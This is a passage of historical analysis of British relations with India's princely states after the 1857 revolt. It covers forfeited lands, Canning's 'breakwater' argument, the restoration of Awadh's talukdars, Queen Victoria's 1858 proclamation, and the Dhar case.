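It is hard to see what evidence could have settled the question, because a ruler who had lost control of his soldiers and one who was hedging between the two sides would both have stayed in the palace, avoided a fight and sent friendly letters. Sindhia's conduct in June 1857 raised the same suspicion, but he was luckier in his political agent. He removed most doubts a year later, when he fought the rebels and lost.

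### Forfeited land and who received it

*A Study of British Relations with the Native States of India, 1858–62* (1967) lists the ten titles the government declared forfeit for rebellion in 1857–58. Eight are listed below, along with what happened to their land. The other two were Tiroha and Shahgarh, both in central India.

| Forfeited territory | What the British did with it |
|---|---|
| Delhi | annexed the city and district; gave Kot Kasim to Jaipur and other outlying lands to Patiala and Nabha |
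| Farrukhabad | annexed it |
| Banpur and Amjhera | gave them to Gwalior |
| Shorapur | gave it to Hyderabad |
| Bijaraghogarh | gave eleven villages to Nagod |
| Porahat | gave it to Saraikela and Kharsawan |
| Dhar | restored it in 1860, but gave a large part to Bhopal |

The lands given to Patiala and Nabha included parts of Jhajjar, whose Muslim nawab the British had hanged. Dhar was the only forfeited state restored to its dynasty, after two Secretaries of State insisted on it.

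The British rewarded loyal rulers with much more than the rebels' estates. Rampur, a small Muslim state in the middle of the revolt, received land for its nawab's help, and Rewa, Charkhari and Kapurthala were also given land. So was Nepal, an independent kingdom whose Gurkhas had fought for the British in Awadh. As Bell points out, some of the grants came out of British territory, which nobody would have expected two years earlier. The new Nizam got back the Raichur Doab, a district his father had assigned to the British along with Berar, but he resented not getting Berar back as well.

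The British also gave rulers titles, gifts and, from 1861, membership of a new order of knighthood, the Star of India. The Nizam worried that wearing its robe would lower him in his subjects' eyes. The Begum of Bhopal, who ruled that state, questioned two officials at length about what the order meant, then remarked that she was lucky "to get a star without going to heaven for it".

The land grants gave the loyal princes a stake in the outcome of 1857. Sindhia held two rebel estates, which he could expect to lose if British power ever failed. A neighbour tempted to revolt could see that his own land might go to a loyal prince.

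### The breakwater argument

Canning made his case for the states in a despatch to the Secretary of State, Sir Charles Wood, dated 30 April 1860. Bell gives other dates for the correspondence, but the Foreign Department's file and The Spectator both give 30 April. Canning wrote mainly to propose that the government recognise the princes' adopted heirs. In the sentence historians usually quote, he wrote that patches of native government had served as "breakwaters to the storm", which would otherwise have swept over the British "in one great wave".

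Historians usually cite Sir John Malcolm's remark about "royal instruments" from the same despatch, where Canning repeats it with approval. Malcolm, who died in 1833, thought British rule would not last fifty years if all of India became British districts. He thought that if the British kept up a number of states "without political power, but as royal instruments", they could stay for as long as they had the strongest navy in Europe.

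Canning published his despatch in India in December 1860, along with Wood's reply. The princes could therefore read how much the Viceroy thought he owed them.

Others soon enlarged the claim. Sir Henry Rawlinson, an MP who had served the Company as a soldier and diplomat, spoke up for the states in the Commons in February 1867. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he repeated an unattributed claim that Hyderabad and Gwalior had saved Madras and Bombay, then said Canning had credited the loyal states of the north-west with stopping a wave that would have run from Bengal to the Indus. The Spectator had already written much the same in 1861. By the 1920s the Chamber of Princes was declaring that the princes of northern India and Salar Jung had "saved the British Empire in India". Most of those who made the claim wanted something for the princes. Rawlinson, for example,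 was asking the government to let the Maharaja of Mysore's adopted son succeed him.

Stripped of its metaphor, the argument has four steps:

1. The princely states were strong enough, or well enough placed, to have changed the result of the war.
2. Nearly all of them held back from the rebellion, and some fought against it.
3. They did so because their rulers had thrones to lose.
4. If the British leave those thrones alone, the rulers will act in the same way in the next crisis.

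### Could the states have changed the result?

The case for Patiala is strong, because the British depended on it for the road to Delhi. Reinforcements from overseas are another explanation for the British victory, but they do little to explain the capture of Delhi, which fell in September 1857, before most of the troops shipped from Britain had landed. They do much more to explain the later campaigns. Soldiers returning from a war in Persia and others diverted from an expedition to China helped to hold the Ganges valley in the summer of 1857, and regiments from Britain made it possible to retake Lucknow the following March. By then the British would probably have won even if a few more states had turned against them, though the war would have lasted longer and killed more people.

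Dalhousie's defenders gave the credit to the Punjab, which supplied the men, money and guns for the siege of Delhi. But the Punjab's regiments could not easily have reached the city without the road that Patiala guarded, and Patiala's guards would have had little to protect without those regiments.

The claim about Hyderabad and Gwalior is much harder to test. It assumes that the armies of Madras and Bombay would have mutinied if the Nizam or Sindhia had called on them to do so. Those armies recruited from different groups than the Bengal army did and had less trouble over caste, and only a few of their units mutinied. Hyderabad would still have been a dangerous enemy, because the Nizam could have cut the overland routes between Madras, Bombay and central India and tied down troops that the British badly needed elsewhere. Elphinstone, who would have had to deal with this danger, plainly believed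 in it. Gwalior was different because the mutineers there already had its best troops, and Sindhia helped the British by delaying them.

The geography of the revolt only partly supports the metaphor. The revolt was worst in Awadh and the neighbouring provinces, where the British governed directly and there were few states to get in its way. But the British also governed most of Bengal, Madras, Bombay and the Punjab directly, and those areas stayed mostly quiet. Mutinies also broke out in Gwalior and Indore, although both were ruled by princes.

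Dalhousie's admirers were quick to notice a further weakness in this argument, which is that none of the states in 1857 was a great military power. The last Indian army that could have taken on the British alone was the Sikh army of Lahore, and the British had broken it up when they annexed the Punjab. If they had kept that kingdom, it might have been a breakwater against the revolt, or it might have marched on Delhi for its own purposes. Malcolm's formula allows for this risk, since he wanted states "without political power". But a ruler with no power could do little to hold back a revolt. Canning's argument works best for states of middling strength, able to hold a road or a city but unable to win a war.

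### Why did they hold back?

Canning's explanation fits the contrast between Patiala and Jhansi. Narinder Singh of Patiala had a secure throne and defended the government that protected it, while Lakshmi Bai of Jhansi fought the British after losing her family's state. Patiala's neighbours had also recently seen how the British punished disloyalty. In 1846 the British deposed the Raja of Nabha and took a quarter of his land because he had failed to help them in their first war with the Sikhs.

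But the rulers of Banpur, Shahgarh and Shorapur also had thrones to lose, and they rebelled. The family of the late Raja of Nagpur had lost its throne three years earlier but stayed loyal, perhaps hoping to earn it back. Bell, who had championed the family while serving as an official at Nagpur, says the Raja's widows and their adopted son kept the Maratha country from rising, and that this saved Hyderabad too. His claim about Hyderabad is surely exaggerated.

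Fear of the rebels probably mattered as much as attachment to the British. The mutineers had killed their officers and now chose their own leaders. A prince who joined them might have found himself their prisoner, as the old emperor more or less was in Delhi. The Spectator wrote in 1861 that the princes had no wish to be "the playthings of their guards". Many rulers must also have guessed that the British would win, and neither this nor fear of the rebels depended on how the British had treated them.

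### If annexation had made the enemies

Bell agreed with Canning about what to do next, but he raised the most damaging objection to the idea that princely rule had saved the British. He thought the annexations had done more than anything else to create the feelings behind the revolt. On this view, the loyal princes had rescued the British from a danger the British had partly caused.

Bell's claim is too broad, because annexation explains little of the mutiny, and his best example, the Rani of Jhansi, rebelled after losing her state. Reigning princes who rebelled simply because they expected to be annexed next are much harder to find. The Nizam seems to have feared annexation, but he did not rebel. That fear may even have kept some princes obedient, because a revolt would have given the British an excuse to annex their states.

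This objection does little to weaken the case for Canning's policy. If annexing states turned their ruling families into enemies, the British had good reason to stop, whatever the surviving princes had done for them. The objection does weaken his account of the revolt, because part of the revolt that the loyal princes held back had come from states the British had already annexed.

### Would they do it again?

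Canning's prediction rested on little more than one rebellion. If princes had behaved well because they feared losing their thrones, a promise to leave them in place might make them less careful. Canning avoided this problem by making the promise conditional. Rulers would no longer risk losing their states for lack of a son, which they could not help, but he kept confiscation as the penalty for disloyalty or a "flagrant breach of engagement". The Spectator thought the promise would also divide the princes, because their dread of extinction was the one thing they had in common. Without it, any prince who rebelled would have only a province's resources to fight an empire.

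Bell gave a more practical reason to expect friendly states to be useful. Many hoped that railways would let Britain reduce its garrison of about 75,000 British soldiers in India. Bell replied that rebels could easily tear up rails and destroy bridges. He cited newspaper reports that Russia was using some 20,000 men to guard the line from St Petersburg to Warsaw during the Polish revolt, and that the Union in the American Civil War would need 100,000 to keep a few hundred miles of track open in hostile country. Where a line ran through a friendly prince's land, the prince's troops could guard it. Patiala had done much the same for the Grand Trunk Road.

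Gwalior was the obvious reason to doubt that treating a prince well would secure his soldiers' loyalty as well as his own. Sindhia had stayed loyal throughout the revolt, but both armies in his state had turned against the British.

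## The turn to alliance with Indian aristocracies

After 1857 many British officials and politicians came to believe that Indians would follow their hereditary rulers, despite the desertions at Gwalior. They regarded princes and great landholders as the "natural leaders" of Indian society, whom ordinary people would obey more readily than any foreign official.

British officials reasoned that rank held Indian society together, so a peasant's ties to his lord and his caste mattered more to him than laws or rents. They believed that British reformers had provoked the revolt by trying to change that society from above, and that peasants had then followed their hereditary leaders, even against a government that had tried to help them. They concluded that the British would be safer if they won over those leaders and stopped trying to reform the rest of society.

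Canning's military case for the states did not depend on the belief in natural leaders. Patiala was useful because its troops could guard the road to Delhi, whatever its peasants thought of their Maharaja. A chief in Kathiawar with a few hundred subjects had no military value, but that belief gave the British a reason to keep him too. It also applied where there were no princes, and the British acted on it most thoroughly in Awadh, which they had annexed and did not intend to give back.

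### Disraeli and the Conservatives

Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative opposition leader in the Commons, made an early version of the argument on 27 July 1857, while the rebels still held Delhi. The government was treating the revolt as a military mutiny, and he replied that "the decline and fall of empires are not affairs of greased cartridges" in a three-hour speech printed in full in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*.

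Disraeli said that the British had built their empire by respecting "Nationality", by which he meant each people's laws, property, religion and rulers. Since about 1848, he argued, they had instead destroyed native authority, unsettled property and tampered with religion. He thought that Dalhousie's refusal to recognise the adopted heir of Satara had frightened every Hindu landholder without a son, because the same law of adoption governed private estates. Officials had also been examining titles to tax-free land. He claimed, on private information, that they had taken back estates worth £500,000 a year in Bengal and £370,000 in Bombay. On religion, he blamed new laws that let converts keep their inheritance and allowed Hindu widows to remarry.

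He called the princely states "safety valves", a phrase he took from an earlier British official in India. Their armies gave restless young men a career that British India could not offer. This argument was about social order and did not depend on those armies fighting for the British. Disraeli wanted the Queen to send a commission to hear Indian grievances and to issue a proclamation promising to respect treaties, property and religion.

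Robert Vernon Smith, president of the Board of Control, answered that Disraeli had no evidence of any conspiracy among the princes. He cited the help that Patiala and Gwalior had given, apparently without knowing that the Gwalior Contingent had mutinied six weeks earlier. But he did not deny that Dalhousie might have gone too far over adoption.

Smith was mostly right about the princes. Disraeli had said that annexation had united them against the British, but most of them stayed loyal. This did surprisingly little damage to Disraeli's conclusion, because the British needed to win the princes back if they were angry and reward them if they were loyal. Since his argument leads to the same policy either way, what the princes actually did does not give it much support.

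*British Conservatism and the Indian Revolt* traces the Conservatives' reading of 1857 to their defence of the aristocracy, landed property and the established church at home. They respected local custom and long-held rights, and they distrusted liberal plans to improve other people. Gopal (1965), in the *Conclusion* to a survey of British policy in India, gives party much less weight. He thinks neither party had clear ideas about India in 1858, and he finds nothing especially Conservative in that year's Act or in the Queen's proclamation. Canning was a Peelite, one of the free traders who had left the Conservatives with Sir Robert Peel, and a close friend of the future Liberal leader Gladstone. Yet Gopal finds his policies in India closer to Conservative attitudes. The Conservatives may have had the argument for alliance first, but Canning seems to have reached it through events in Awadh.

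### The confiscation order

The land settlement of 1856 favoured Awadh's villages and hit the talukdars hard. Sir Henry Lawrence, who took charge at Lucknow in the spring of 1857, reported within a month that the talukdars around Faizabad had lost half their villages and some had lost all of them. When the revolt came, nearly all the talukdars joined it.

On 3 March 1858 Canning sent a proclamation to Sir James Outram, then Chief Commissioner of Awadh, to publish once Lucknow had fallen. He named six loyal landholders who would keep their estates, promised rewards to others who could prove their loyalty, and confiscated every other right to land in the province. Rebels who surrendered at once would keep their lives and honour, unless they had murdered English people. They would have to rely on the "justice and mercy" of the government for their land.

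Outram protested that the order would hit almost all the landholders in Awadh, because he doubted that even a dozen had kept clear of the rebels. He expected them to go home and fight a guerrilla war that would kill thousands of Europeans. He thought that if the British secured their estates instead, the landholders would help restore order and most of the army could leave. Canning added a promise of great leniency to anyone who promptly came forward to help. But he would not offer easier terms at the outset, because he thought that would treat the rebels as enemies who had won.

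The order reached London just after the Conservatives had taken office, with Lord Ellenborough, a former Governor-General, as president of the Board of Control. Papers Past's *India. The Revolt of Oude* reprints the rebuke he sent Canning through the Secret Committee on 19 April. He called the order "the disinheritance of a people". He wrote that the British had dethroned a faithful ally on doubtful legal grounds and then taken land from the most influential families. He thought the fighting in Awadh looked more like "legitimate war" than rebellion. He also objected that Canning had punished all but a few of the people, when other conquerors had spared most of them.

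*Lord Canning's Oudh Proclamation*, a chapter of a late Victorian history that takes Canning's side, says Ellenborough had seen the proclamation without any explanation. Vernon Smith had failed to pass on a private letter in which Canning promised to send an explanation. But Ellenborough knew more than this suggests, because he acknowledged in his despatch the instructions Canning had sent to Outram with the proclamation. He complained that the people of Awadh would see only the proclamation.

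Ellenborough then showed the despatch to the radical MP John Bright so that the Commons would learn its contents. He had now publicly told rebels who were still fighting that a British minister partly agreed with them. The debate that followed seemed likely to bring down the government, and in May Ellenborough took all the blame and resigned, while Canning stayed in office.

### How the talukdars came back

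Canning defended himself in a despatch of 17 June 1858, quoted at length in The Spectator's *Lord Canning's Reply to Lord Ellenborough*. He had already ruled out execution, transportation and prison for rebels who had not committed murder, because they had been British subjects for little more than a year and some had lost land unjustly. He still had to decide who should have the land. Restoring the arrangements of early 1857 would give it to villagers who had joined the revolt despite everything the British had done for them, while restoring those of 1856 would reward the talukdars for rebelling.

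Confiscation solved this difficulty for Canning by cancelling every existing title. The government could then grant the estates again on its own conditions, and a talukdar who recovered his land would owe it to the British. The historian Thomas Metcalf (1961), in *The Influence of the Mutiny of 1857 on Land Policy in India*, quotes Canning's later claim that a return to the talukdars was possible "by it alone and by no other means".

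Robert Montgomery, who replaced Outram, used the order as a threat but seldom carried it out. Talukdars who submitted generally got estates, and by Canning's count only fourteen lost all title to land. In July 1859 an MP asked whether the government was restoring the talukdars' rights while treating those of the peasants as forfeit. Sir Charles Wood, the new Secretary of State, denied it. According to Hansard, he explained that most of those who submitted in the first ten months had been admitted to a settlement on condition that they actively assisted the government. That October Canning received the landholders at a durbar, or ceremonial court, in Lucknow. The British now used such show and honours to court Indian aristocrats. According to The Spectator's *Lord Canning in Oude*, he confirmed the landholders in their "fiefs" in return for loyalty.

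The government also gave talukdars powers as magistrates and revenue officers on their estates. Charles Wingfield, Montgomery's successor, compared the talukdars to tehsildars, the Indian officials who ran subdivisions of districts. He wrote that they acted under the same checks, but that within those limits "there is no authority but their own". Wood approved of the scheme but urged Canning not to let talukdars judge cases in which they had a personal interest.

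In 1869 *The Oudh Estates Act* put the settlement into law and gave the talukdars a "permanent, heritable and transferable right" in their estates. They could now sell or bequeath land much more freely than Hindu or Muslim family law had allowed. *Decadence of a Society* (Sheel, 1980), a review of a later book by Metcalf, describes their gradual change from "rulers of men" into landlords living on rent.

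### Why court men who had rebelled?

The best evidence of the talukdars' influence was their revolt, in which they raised whole districts against the British. The villagers had not kept even one district loyal, and in October 1858 Canning concluded that the village occupants deserved "little consideration from us".

The British were also short of troops. Canning believed that three-quarters of the talukdars would come over if he had enough soldiers to protect those who did. A talukdar who changed sides could help to quiet his own district, which the British then did not have to garrison, so they were willing to forgive a good deal. Man Singh, a powerful raja, had been conspicuously loyal in the summer of 1857 and had then joined the rebels. He was still allowed to claim land he had lost at annexation, provided he gave the government "hearty support".

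These are good reasons to bargain with the armed talukdars, whether or not the peasants liked them. But Canning also concluded that the peasants had shown they preferred to obey the talukdars. Metcalf thinks this extremely unlikely, and that the villagers more likely joined the talukdars out of a shared loyalty to the deposed king or because they feared the talukdars' armed followers. Canning's own words suggest fear, since he wrote that not one villager had "dared to be loyal" to the British.

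His description of the talukdars, if accurate, is even more awkward for the theory, because it suggests that little about their leadership was natural. A few came from ancient families, he wrote, but most were former governors, tax collectors and revenue contractors who had taken their villages by force or fraud under a weak government.

*The rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58*, an Oxford thesis on popular resistance, offers better support for the idea. It argues that talukdars and peasants depended on each other before 1856, and that the first British revenue settlement destroyed this relationship. Villagers would then have had their own reasons to follow their lords. But a British grant could not easily restore the relationship. A talukdar who needed armed followers had some reason to keep his peasants content, and probably had less once British courts and police enforced his rents. In 1817, Munro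 had seen the protection of British troops have the same effect on princes, who had less reason to keep their subjects content.

### Metcalf's account, and the officials who disagreed

Metcalf argues that the lessons the British drew from 1857 changed the direction of their policy. In the 1830s reformers such as Thomas Macaulay had expected law, education and free trade to transform Indian society quickly. Dalhousie's dealings with the princes and his preference for villages over landlords fitted that confidence. After the revolt, Canning restored the talukdars in Awadh, gave some of the Punjab's chiefs new powers, and committed Britain to keeping the princely states, all of which Metcalf treats as one reaction. Older officials such as Malcolm and Sir Henry Lawrence had argued for the aristocracy for years without success, and the revolt allowed their minority view to prevail.

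In later work Metcalf called the last decades of the century a "golden age" for the princes, but Keen disputes this. She finds that British support for adult rulers often did little more than arbitrate between factions at court, and that the British drive for efficient administration deprived many princes of real influence. The British may still have valued them in principle as natural leaders.

John Lawrence, Sir Henry's younger brother, was the most important opponent of the new policy. As an official in the Punjab he had argued for dealing directly with the peasants, and in 1852 Dalhousie had backed him against Henry. After the rebellion he sat on the Council of India in London, where he objected to Canning's plans for the Punjab's chiefs, or sirdars. Wood reported that Lawrence thought very few sirdars were fit to be trusted. Lawrence also saw danger in letting them consolidate their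 lands, and disliked giving up any village "from our mild superintendence to the grasp of a sirdar".

Lawrence's best evidence was the Punjab, which had stayed loyal in 1857 although its chiefs had fared much like Awadh's talukdars. Canning's supporters could answer that the province had far more British troops and had not supplied most of the men in the mutinous Bengal army. Some of Lawrence's own colleagues were unconvinced, including Montgomery, his former right-hand man in the Punjab.

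Lawrence became Viceroy in 1864 and ordered an inquiry into whether Awadh's tenants had occupancy rights, which would let them stay on their land as long as they paid the rent. Wingfield had not looked for such rights because he was sure none existed. The talukdars' friends in the House of Lords complained that the government was hunting for rights the peasants did not claim. Hansard also records the reply that Lawrence was extending Canning's policy, not reversing it. This was partly true, because Canning and Wood had both wanted to protect the smaller holders beneath the talukdars. The dispute ended in a compromise in 1868, and the talukdars kept their estates even though the policy's leading critic was Viceroy.

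### Henry Maine and the theory of custom

Canning had based his policy on one rebellion, but Sir Henry Maine, the jurist who wrote about treaties and sanads, gave later officials something closer to a theory. Maine was the legal member of the Viceroy's council from 1862 to 1869. His best-known books, *Ancient Law* (1861) and *Village-Communities in the East and West* (1871), compared Indian institutions with those of early Europe. He thought custom and kinship governed people in India and early Europe, while modern Europeans increasingly lived by individual contract.

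The political theorist Karuna Mantena argues that this helped the British justify their empire in a new way. According to a London Review of Books review of her 2010 book, *Alibis of Empire*, they had earlier promised to develop and civilise the people they ruled. The rebellion and the disappointing results of reform made that promise hard to believe. Maine's work let officials blame the failure on Indian society, which they now described as stuck at an early stage of social evolution. Mantena calls this an "alibi" because it moved responsibility away from the rulers, who could present their continued presence as a practical response to the society they had found.

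The theory also suited indirect rule, or governing through existing rulers. If custom held a society together and foreign law would break it up, it made sense to leave the customary authorities in place. The London Review of Books' *What is a tribe*, which draws on Mantena, adds that indirect rule accepted such differences and also aimed to reproduce them as custom.

Maine's books cannot have prompted the policy, because Canning had restored most of the talukdars before *Ancient Law* appeared. They also do not clearly support it. Maine was interested in the old village community, which many talukdars had taken over, so a reader who took him seriously could have sided with John Lawrence. Maine himself took a middle position in the tenancy dispute. He wrote in 1865 that he would protect every cultivator who had already held his land for twelve years, but would let nobody acquire that protection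 in future.

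## Queen Victoria's 1858 proclamation and its promise to the princes

On 1 November 1858, at Allahabad, Lord Canning announced that Queen Victoria had taken over the government of India from the East India Company. He published a proclamation in her name that also set out how she meant to rule. In two short paragraphs on the princes, the Queen accepted the Company's treaties with them, said that she wanted no more territory, and promised to respect their rights.

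### Who wrote it

Lord Derby, the Conservative prime minister, drafted the proclamation with his cabinet in August 1858, after Parliament agreed to end the Company's rule. The radical MP John Bright had already told the Commons that he wanted it to offer an amnesty, security for Indian property, recognition of adopted heirs, and religious toleration. The main points of Derby's plan included an amnesty, toleration, property rights, and the acceptance of all treaties with Indian rulers, according to the historian Miles Taylor, who reconstructs the drafting in *Empress: Queen Victoria and India* (2018).

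The ministers had the most trouble with religion. They wanted to assure Indians that nobody would force Christianity on them, but they needed the support of Christians at home. Lord Stanley, Derby's son and the first Secretary of State for India, told a delegation of missionary societies that the government would stay neutral, and people took him to have called Christianity merely "the religion of Europe". Disraeli warned him that no government could survive if it seemed to slight the country's religious feelings. Spencer Walpole, the Home Secretary, was more concerned with style. He wanted to replace references to the British government with references to the Queen herself, partly to appeal to "an oriental imagination" and partly to convince Indians that the transfer of power was real.

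Lord Malmesbury, the Foreign Secretary, showed the Queen the draft while she was visiting her daughter at Potsdam, in Prussia, and she told him that it "must be almost entirely remodelled". She wanted to speak as "we" throughout, to explain her tolerance by her attachment to her own faith, to promise prosperity and not just the relief of poverty, and to preserve ancient laws and customs. She asked Derby to write the text himself and to remember that "it is a female Sovereign who speaks to more than 100 millions" of people after a civil war. Malmesbury told Derby that the draft read too much like a magistrate's notice after a parish meeting.

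It is not clear how far the Queen's comments shaped the final text. According to *The Trial of the King of Dehli, and the Queen's Proclamation*, a chapter of a Victorian history of the revolt, Malmesbury warned Derby by telegram that she was unhappy, and Derby rewrote the draft before her memorandum arrived, meeting every objection in it. In Taylor's account, Derby replied that the printers already had his text and he could no longer compare it with her comments, but he was sure he had avoided everything she disliked. Most of what she wanted appeared in the published text. But she had also wanted Indians "placed on an equality with the subjects of the British Crown", and the text says only that she owed them the same duties as her other subjects. The Victorian account is therefore wrong to say that Derby met all her objections.

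None of the objections Taylor describes directly concerned the princes. The paragraphs about the princes seem to have been the ministers' work, and they fit the Conservatives' respect for old rulers and long-held rights.

### What the Queen promised the princes

In her *Proclamation concerning India*, Queen Victoria told the princes that she accepted all the "Treaties and Engagements" the Company had made with them and would "scrupulously" maintain them. This changed little legally, because Parliament had already made the treaties binding on her, but it did assure the princes that their agreements would outlive the Company. She did not say who would decide what a treaty meant, and Dalhousie had claimed to be respecting Satara's treaty when he annexed the state. The word "Engagements" was probably broad enough to include the grants and lesser agreements of the many states without a treaty.

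The real change of policy came in the words "We desire no extension of Our present territorial Possessions". Dalhousie had followed the government's 1841 rule of accepting any just gain of territory, but the Queen now said publicly that she wanted no more. However, she was expressing a wish and did not promise never to annex territory. Her "present" possessions also included Satara, Nagpur, Jhansi and Awadh, which the British had already annexed, so their former ruling families gained nothing. The British still annexed Upper Burma, an independent kingdom, in 1886.

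She added that she would let nobody attack her dominions or rights "with impunity" and would "sanction no encroachment on those of others". This was partly a warning to her own officials, who could no longer count on London's approval if they took a prince's land. But she did not define anybody's rights. Dalhousie had claimed that lapsed states belonged to the Company by right, so he did not consider taking one an encroachment. A later Viceroy could have revived the doctrine of lapse without contradicting this promise, although he would have found it hard to reconcile with the Queen's statement that she did not desire more land.

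Finally, she promised to respect the "Rights, Dignity, and Honour of Native Princes as Our own". The promise of dignity mattered after the auction of the Nagpur jewels. She also mentioned the princes separately from "Our own Subjects", which suggested that they were not simply subjects. But in the same sentence she hoped that both would enjoy the prosperity that only "internal Peace and good Government" could secure. Residents who wanted to interfere could cite her words on good government, even though princes could cite her promise to respect their rights.

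Victoria did not say in the proclamation what would happen to a prince who governed badly. Canning's government continued to intervene against misrule in Karauli, Alwar and several smaller states, as *A Study of British Relations with the Native States of India, 1858–62* records, and the proclamation did not clearly forbid this.

She also said nothing about succession, although Bright had asked for a promise to recognise adopted heirs, and lapse had depended on refusing them. Her closest statement was a promise to pay "due regard" to India's ancient rights and customs when making and administering the law. It followed a sentence about inherited land and seems to have been about British India, not the princes' thrones. Yet *The Trial of the King of Dehli* reports that princes and landowners saw the proclamation as a charter making their right of adoption "absolutely inviolate". If so, they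 had read into it a promise the Queen had not made. Canning had to make that promise separately over the next few years.

### What could make it bind

The proclamation was a one-sided promise that no prince had negotiated or signed. The Queen looked for "the like observance" of the treaties from the princes, but the British alone would judge whether a prince had observed them. A prince also could not take her to court, as the Nawab of the Carnatic had found when he sued the Company.

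Indians in British India could go to court, but the Queen's words carried little legal weight there. In the early 1860s new laws allowed only justices of the peace, who were usually white, to send accused Europeans to the higher courts. The British Indian Association, which spoke for Bengali landowners, protested to Canning that this went against the "spirit" of the proclamation. In 1872 the government tightened the rule further, and Taylor remarks that a Maltese merchant or an Australian sheep farmer could now qualify but an Indian could not.

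The promise had one advantage over the Company's treaties in that it was widely known. Canning received the final text only in mid-October. In about two weeks his staff had it translated and sent out, and officials read it aloud from Peshawar to Mysore, in the princely states, and as far away as Singapore. In the Punjab every village received a copy. The hurry showed at Madras, where only the troops attended because nobody had had time to advertise the ceremony, and at Bombay, where the Custom House flew the Union Jack upside down. The India Office later printed the translations together as *The proclamation of Queen Victoria in assuming the direct Government of Hindustan* (1859). After that, no official could easily claim that the promise was a private understanding or that a prince had misremembered it.

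The Queen's name on the promise also mattered. When the Company broke its word, people blamed a trading corporation that many in London already disliked. Anyone who accused the government of breaking the proclamation was accusing it of dishonouring the Queen. The Duke of Argyll saw a risk in this, observing that the sovereign's personal authority had now come "within the circle of political contention".

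J. M. Ludlow, a Christian socialist who wrote on India, called the proclamation "British India's Magna Charta". He predicted that governors might break every one of its promises, but that each promise would "survive its own violation". English kings had often broken Magna Carta and then had to confirm it again. The comparison partly holds, because later monarchs did repeat Victoria's assurances, as George V did in 1921 when he set up the Chamber of Princes. But the English barons could fight a king who broke his word, and a maharaja had little hope of doing that after 1858. He had to persuade the British instead, especially those in London.

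### Dhar

Dhar, a small Maratha state in central India, shows how hard that could be. Its Raja, Anand Rao, was a boy of about thirteen who had just succeeded by adoption when the rebellion broke out. On 31 August 1857 some of the state's hired soldiers mutinied and seized its fort, and in October they joined other rebels in attacking two nearby British stations. Colonel Durand besieged and captured the fort. In December Canning's government decided that the boy could "never hope" to get his state back. It later awarded the fort's treasure to the troops.

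Durand held that the boy's court had let the mutineers take the fort and had welcomed them back from their raids. John Dickinson, who campaigned in London for the princes, denied this in *Dhar Not Restored* (1864). He quoted a letter in which the Rani of Dhar said she had asked the British for help so often that they took offence. He also found a report that Durand had forwarded days after the mutiny, commenting that no chief in the region could control his soldiers. Dickinson was a partisan, and the court may have known more than he conceded. But if Durand was right about the region, it is hard to see why Dhar lost everything when Gwalior, whose own contingent had mutinied, received a reward.

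According to Hansard, Stanley told the Commons on 11 June 1858 that the government would disallow the annexation of Dhar. In his despatch of 22 June, which Dickinson quotes, he made the same comparison, writing that the British could not "consistently punish" a weak state for failing to control its troops when Gwalior, Indore and the British themselves had failed to control theirs. He told Canning to investigate and to arrange for the boy's eventual restoration. If new evidence justified taking Dhar from the family, Canning was to suggest how to give it to another Indian ally.

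Stanley gave these orders more than four months before the proclamation, so it cannot have caused them. They were an early application of the same policy. On 12 August Canning's government replied to its agent in central India that it saw "no reason whatever" to change its decision. Canning was therefore holding a princely state against the orders of the Queen's ministers when he announced at Allahabad that she desired no more territory.

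According to Hansard, Stanley told the Commons in February 1859 that Canning had written to him privately about the difficulties of restoring Dhar, so Dickinson is not quite fair in saying that Canning ignored even Stanley's private enquiries. But Stanley received no official answer before he left office, despite further orders that spring. Dickinson asked friendly MPs, including Bright, to keep raising the matter. Stanley's successor, Sir Charles Wood, got a reply in December 1859, in which Canning asked him to uphold the confiscation. Wood refused, and in March 1860 he promised the Commons that the British would hold Dhar only until its heir came of age.

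Wood did keep back one outlying district, Bhairseah, which went to Bhopal. He told the Commons that the transfer would save the Indian treasury between £2,000 and £3,000 a year, while Dickinson put the cost to Dhar at £10,000, a fifth of its income. Both figures could be right, because the British had been running the district and paying Dhar £10,000 a year for it, which was more than they collected there. Dhar also did not get back its treasure and jewels, which Dickinson valued at £80,000.

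Anand Rao turned eighteen in April 1862 but did not receive full powers. Sir Richmond Shakespear, the government's agent in central India, had publicly promised them without conditions, but Wood insisted that Anand Rao must first be fit to rule. When Stanley asked about the case again in 1864, Wood replied, according to Hansard, that the young man had been too weak "in body and mind". Dickinson said that he was intelligent and had mastered three languages, and that local people suspected officials of delaying because a British officer was paid £1,200 a year to manage the state. The British Library's *Papers regarding Dhar State* include a file from autumn 1864 on returning the state's management to him, so the pressure had probably begun to work by then.

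Dhar survived as a state, unlike Satara, and its supporters in Parliament could hold the government to its promise to respect princes' rights. But the promise alone was not enough. They also had the help of a former Secretary of State who felt that Canning had ignored him, and of a campaigner in London who kept pressing the case. A small state without such allies might have waited much longer.

Dickinson feared that officials would use charges of incompetence to take control of other states without formally annexing them. In Dhar, they had already kept the prince from governing while leaving his state in existence.

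### Hazrat Mahal's reply

Begum Hazrat Mahal, a wife of the deposed King of Awadh, had stayed in Lucknow when he went into exile in Calcutta. In 1857 the rebels there put her young son, Birjis Qadr, on the throne, and she became one of their leaders. She was still resisting in the north of Awadh when the Queen's proclamation appeared, and she answered it with a proclamation in her son's name. The National Archives of India hold a translation of her reply among the Foreign Department's papers for 1858. *The Leader* summarised it briefly for London readers on its "Continental Notes" page in January 1859, reporting her view that nobody could believe anything an English government said.

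Begum Hazrat Mahal of Awadh had a good argument against the Queen's promise to keep the Company's treaties. The Company had made treaties with Awadh and other states and had taken their land anyway, so she saw nothing new in an offer to continue them. She asked why the Queen did not give Awadh back if she meant to rule differently. The Begum also warned her people not to trust the offer of pardon. The Queen had promised a full pardon to most rebels who went home before 1 January 1859, but she guaranteed leaders of the revolt only their lives and offered nothing to those who had murdered British subjects.

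The Leader reasoned that the Queen's offer was working, because the Begum would hardly have bothered to answer an offer that nobody believed. Many rebels did surrender on its terms, perhaps because they trusted the Queen or perhaps only because they saw that they were losing.

The Begum was right about Awadh. The British gave most of the talukdars their estates back but never restored the dynasty, and she died in exile in Nepal. The British did stop annexing the states of princes who still had thrones, so she was wrong about them. But she could not have known this at the end of 1858, when the Viceroy who had published the Queen's promise was still refusing to give up Dhar.

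## Canning's adoption grants and the security of dynasties

After the Queen's proclamation, a childless ruler still could not know whether his state would survive his death. Lord Canning settled the question in 1862 with sanads, or written grants, promising that the British would recognise a ruler's adopted heir as long as the dynasty stayed loyal.

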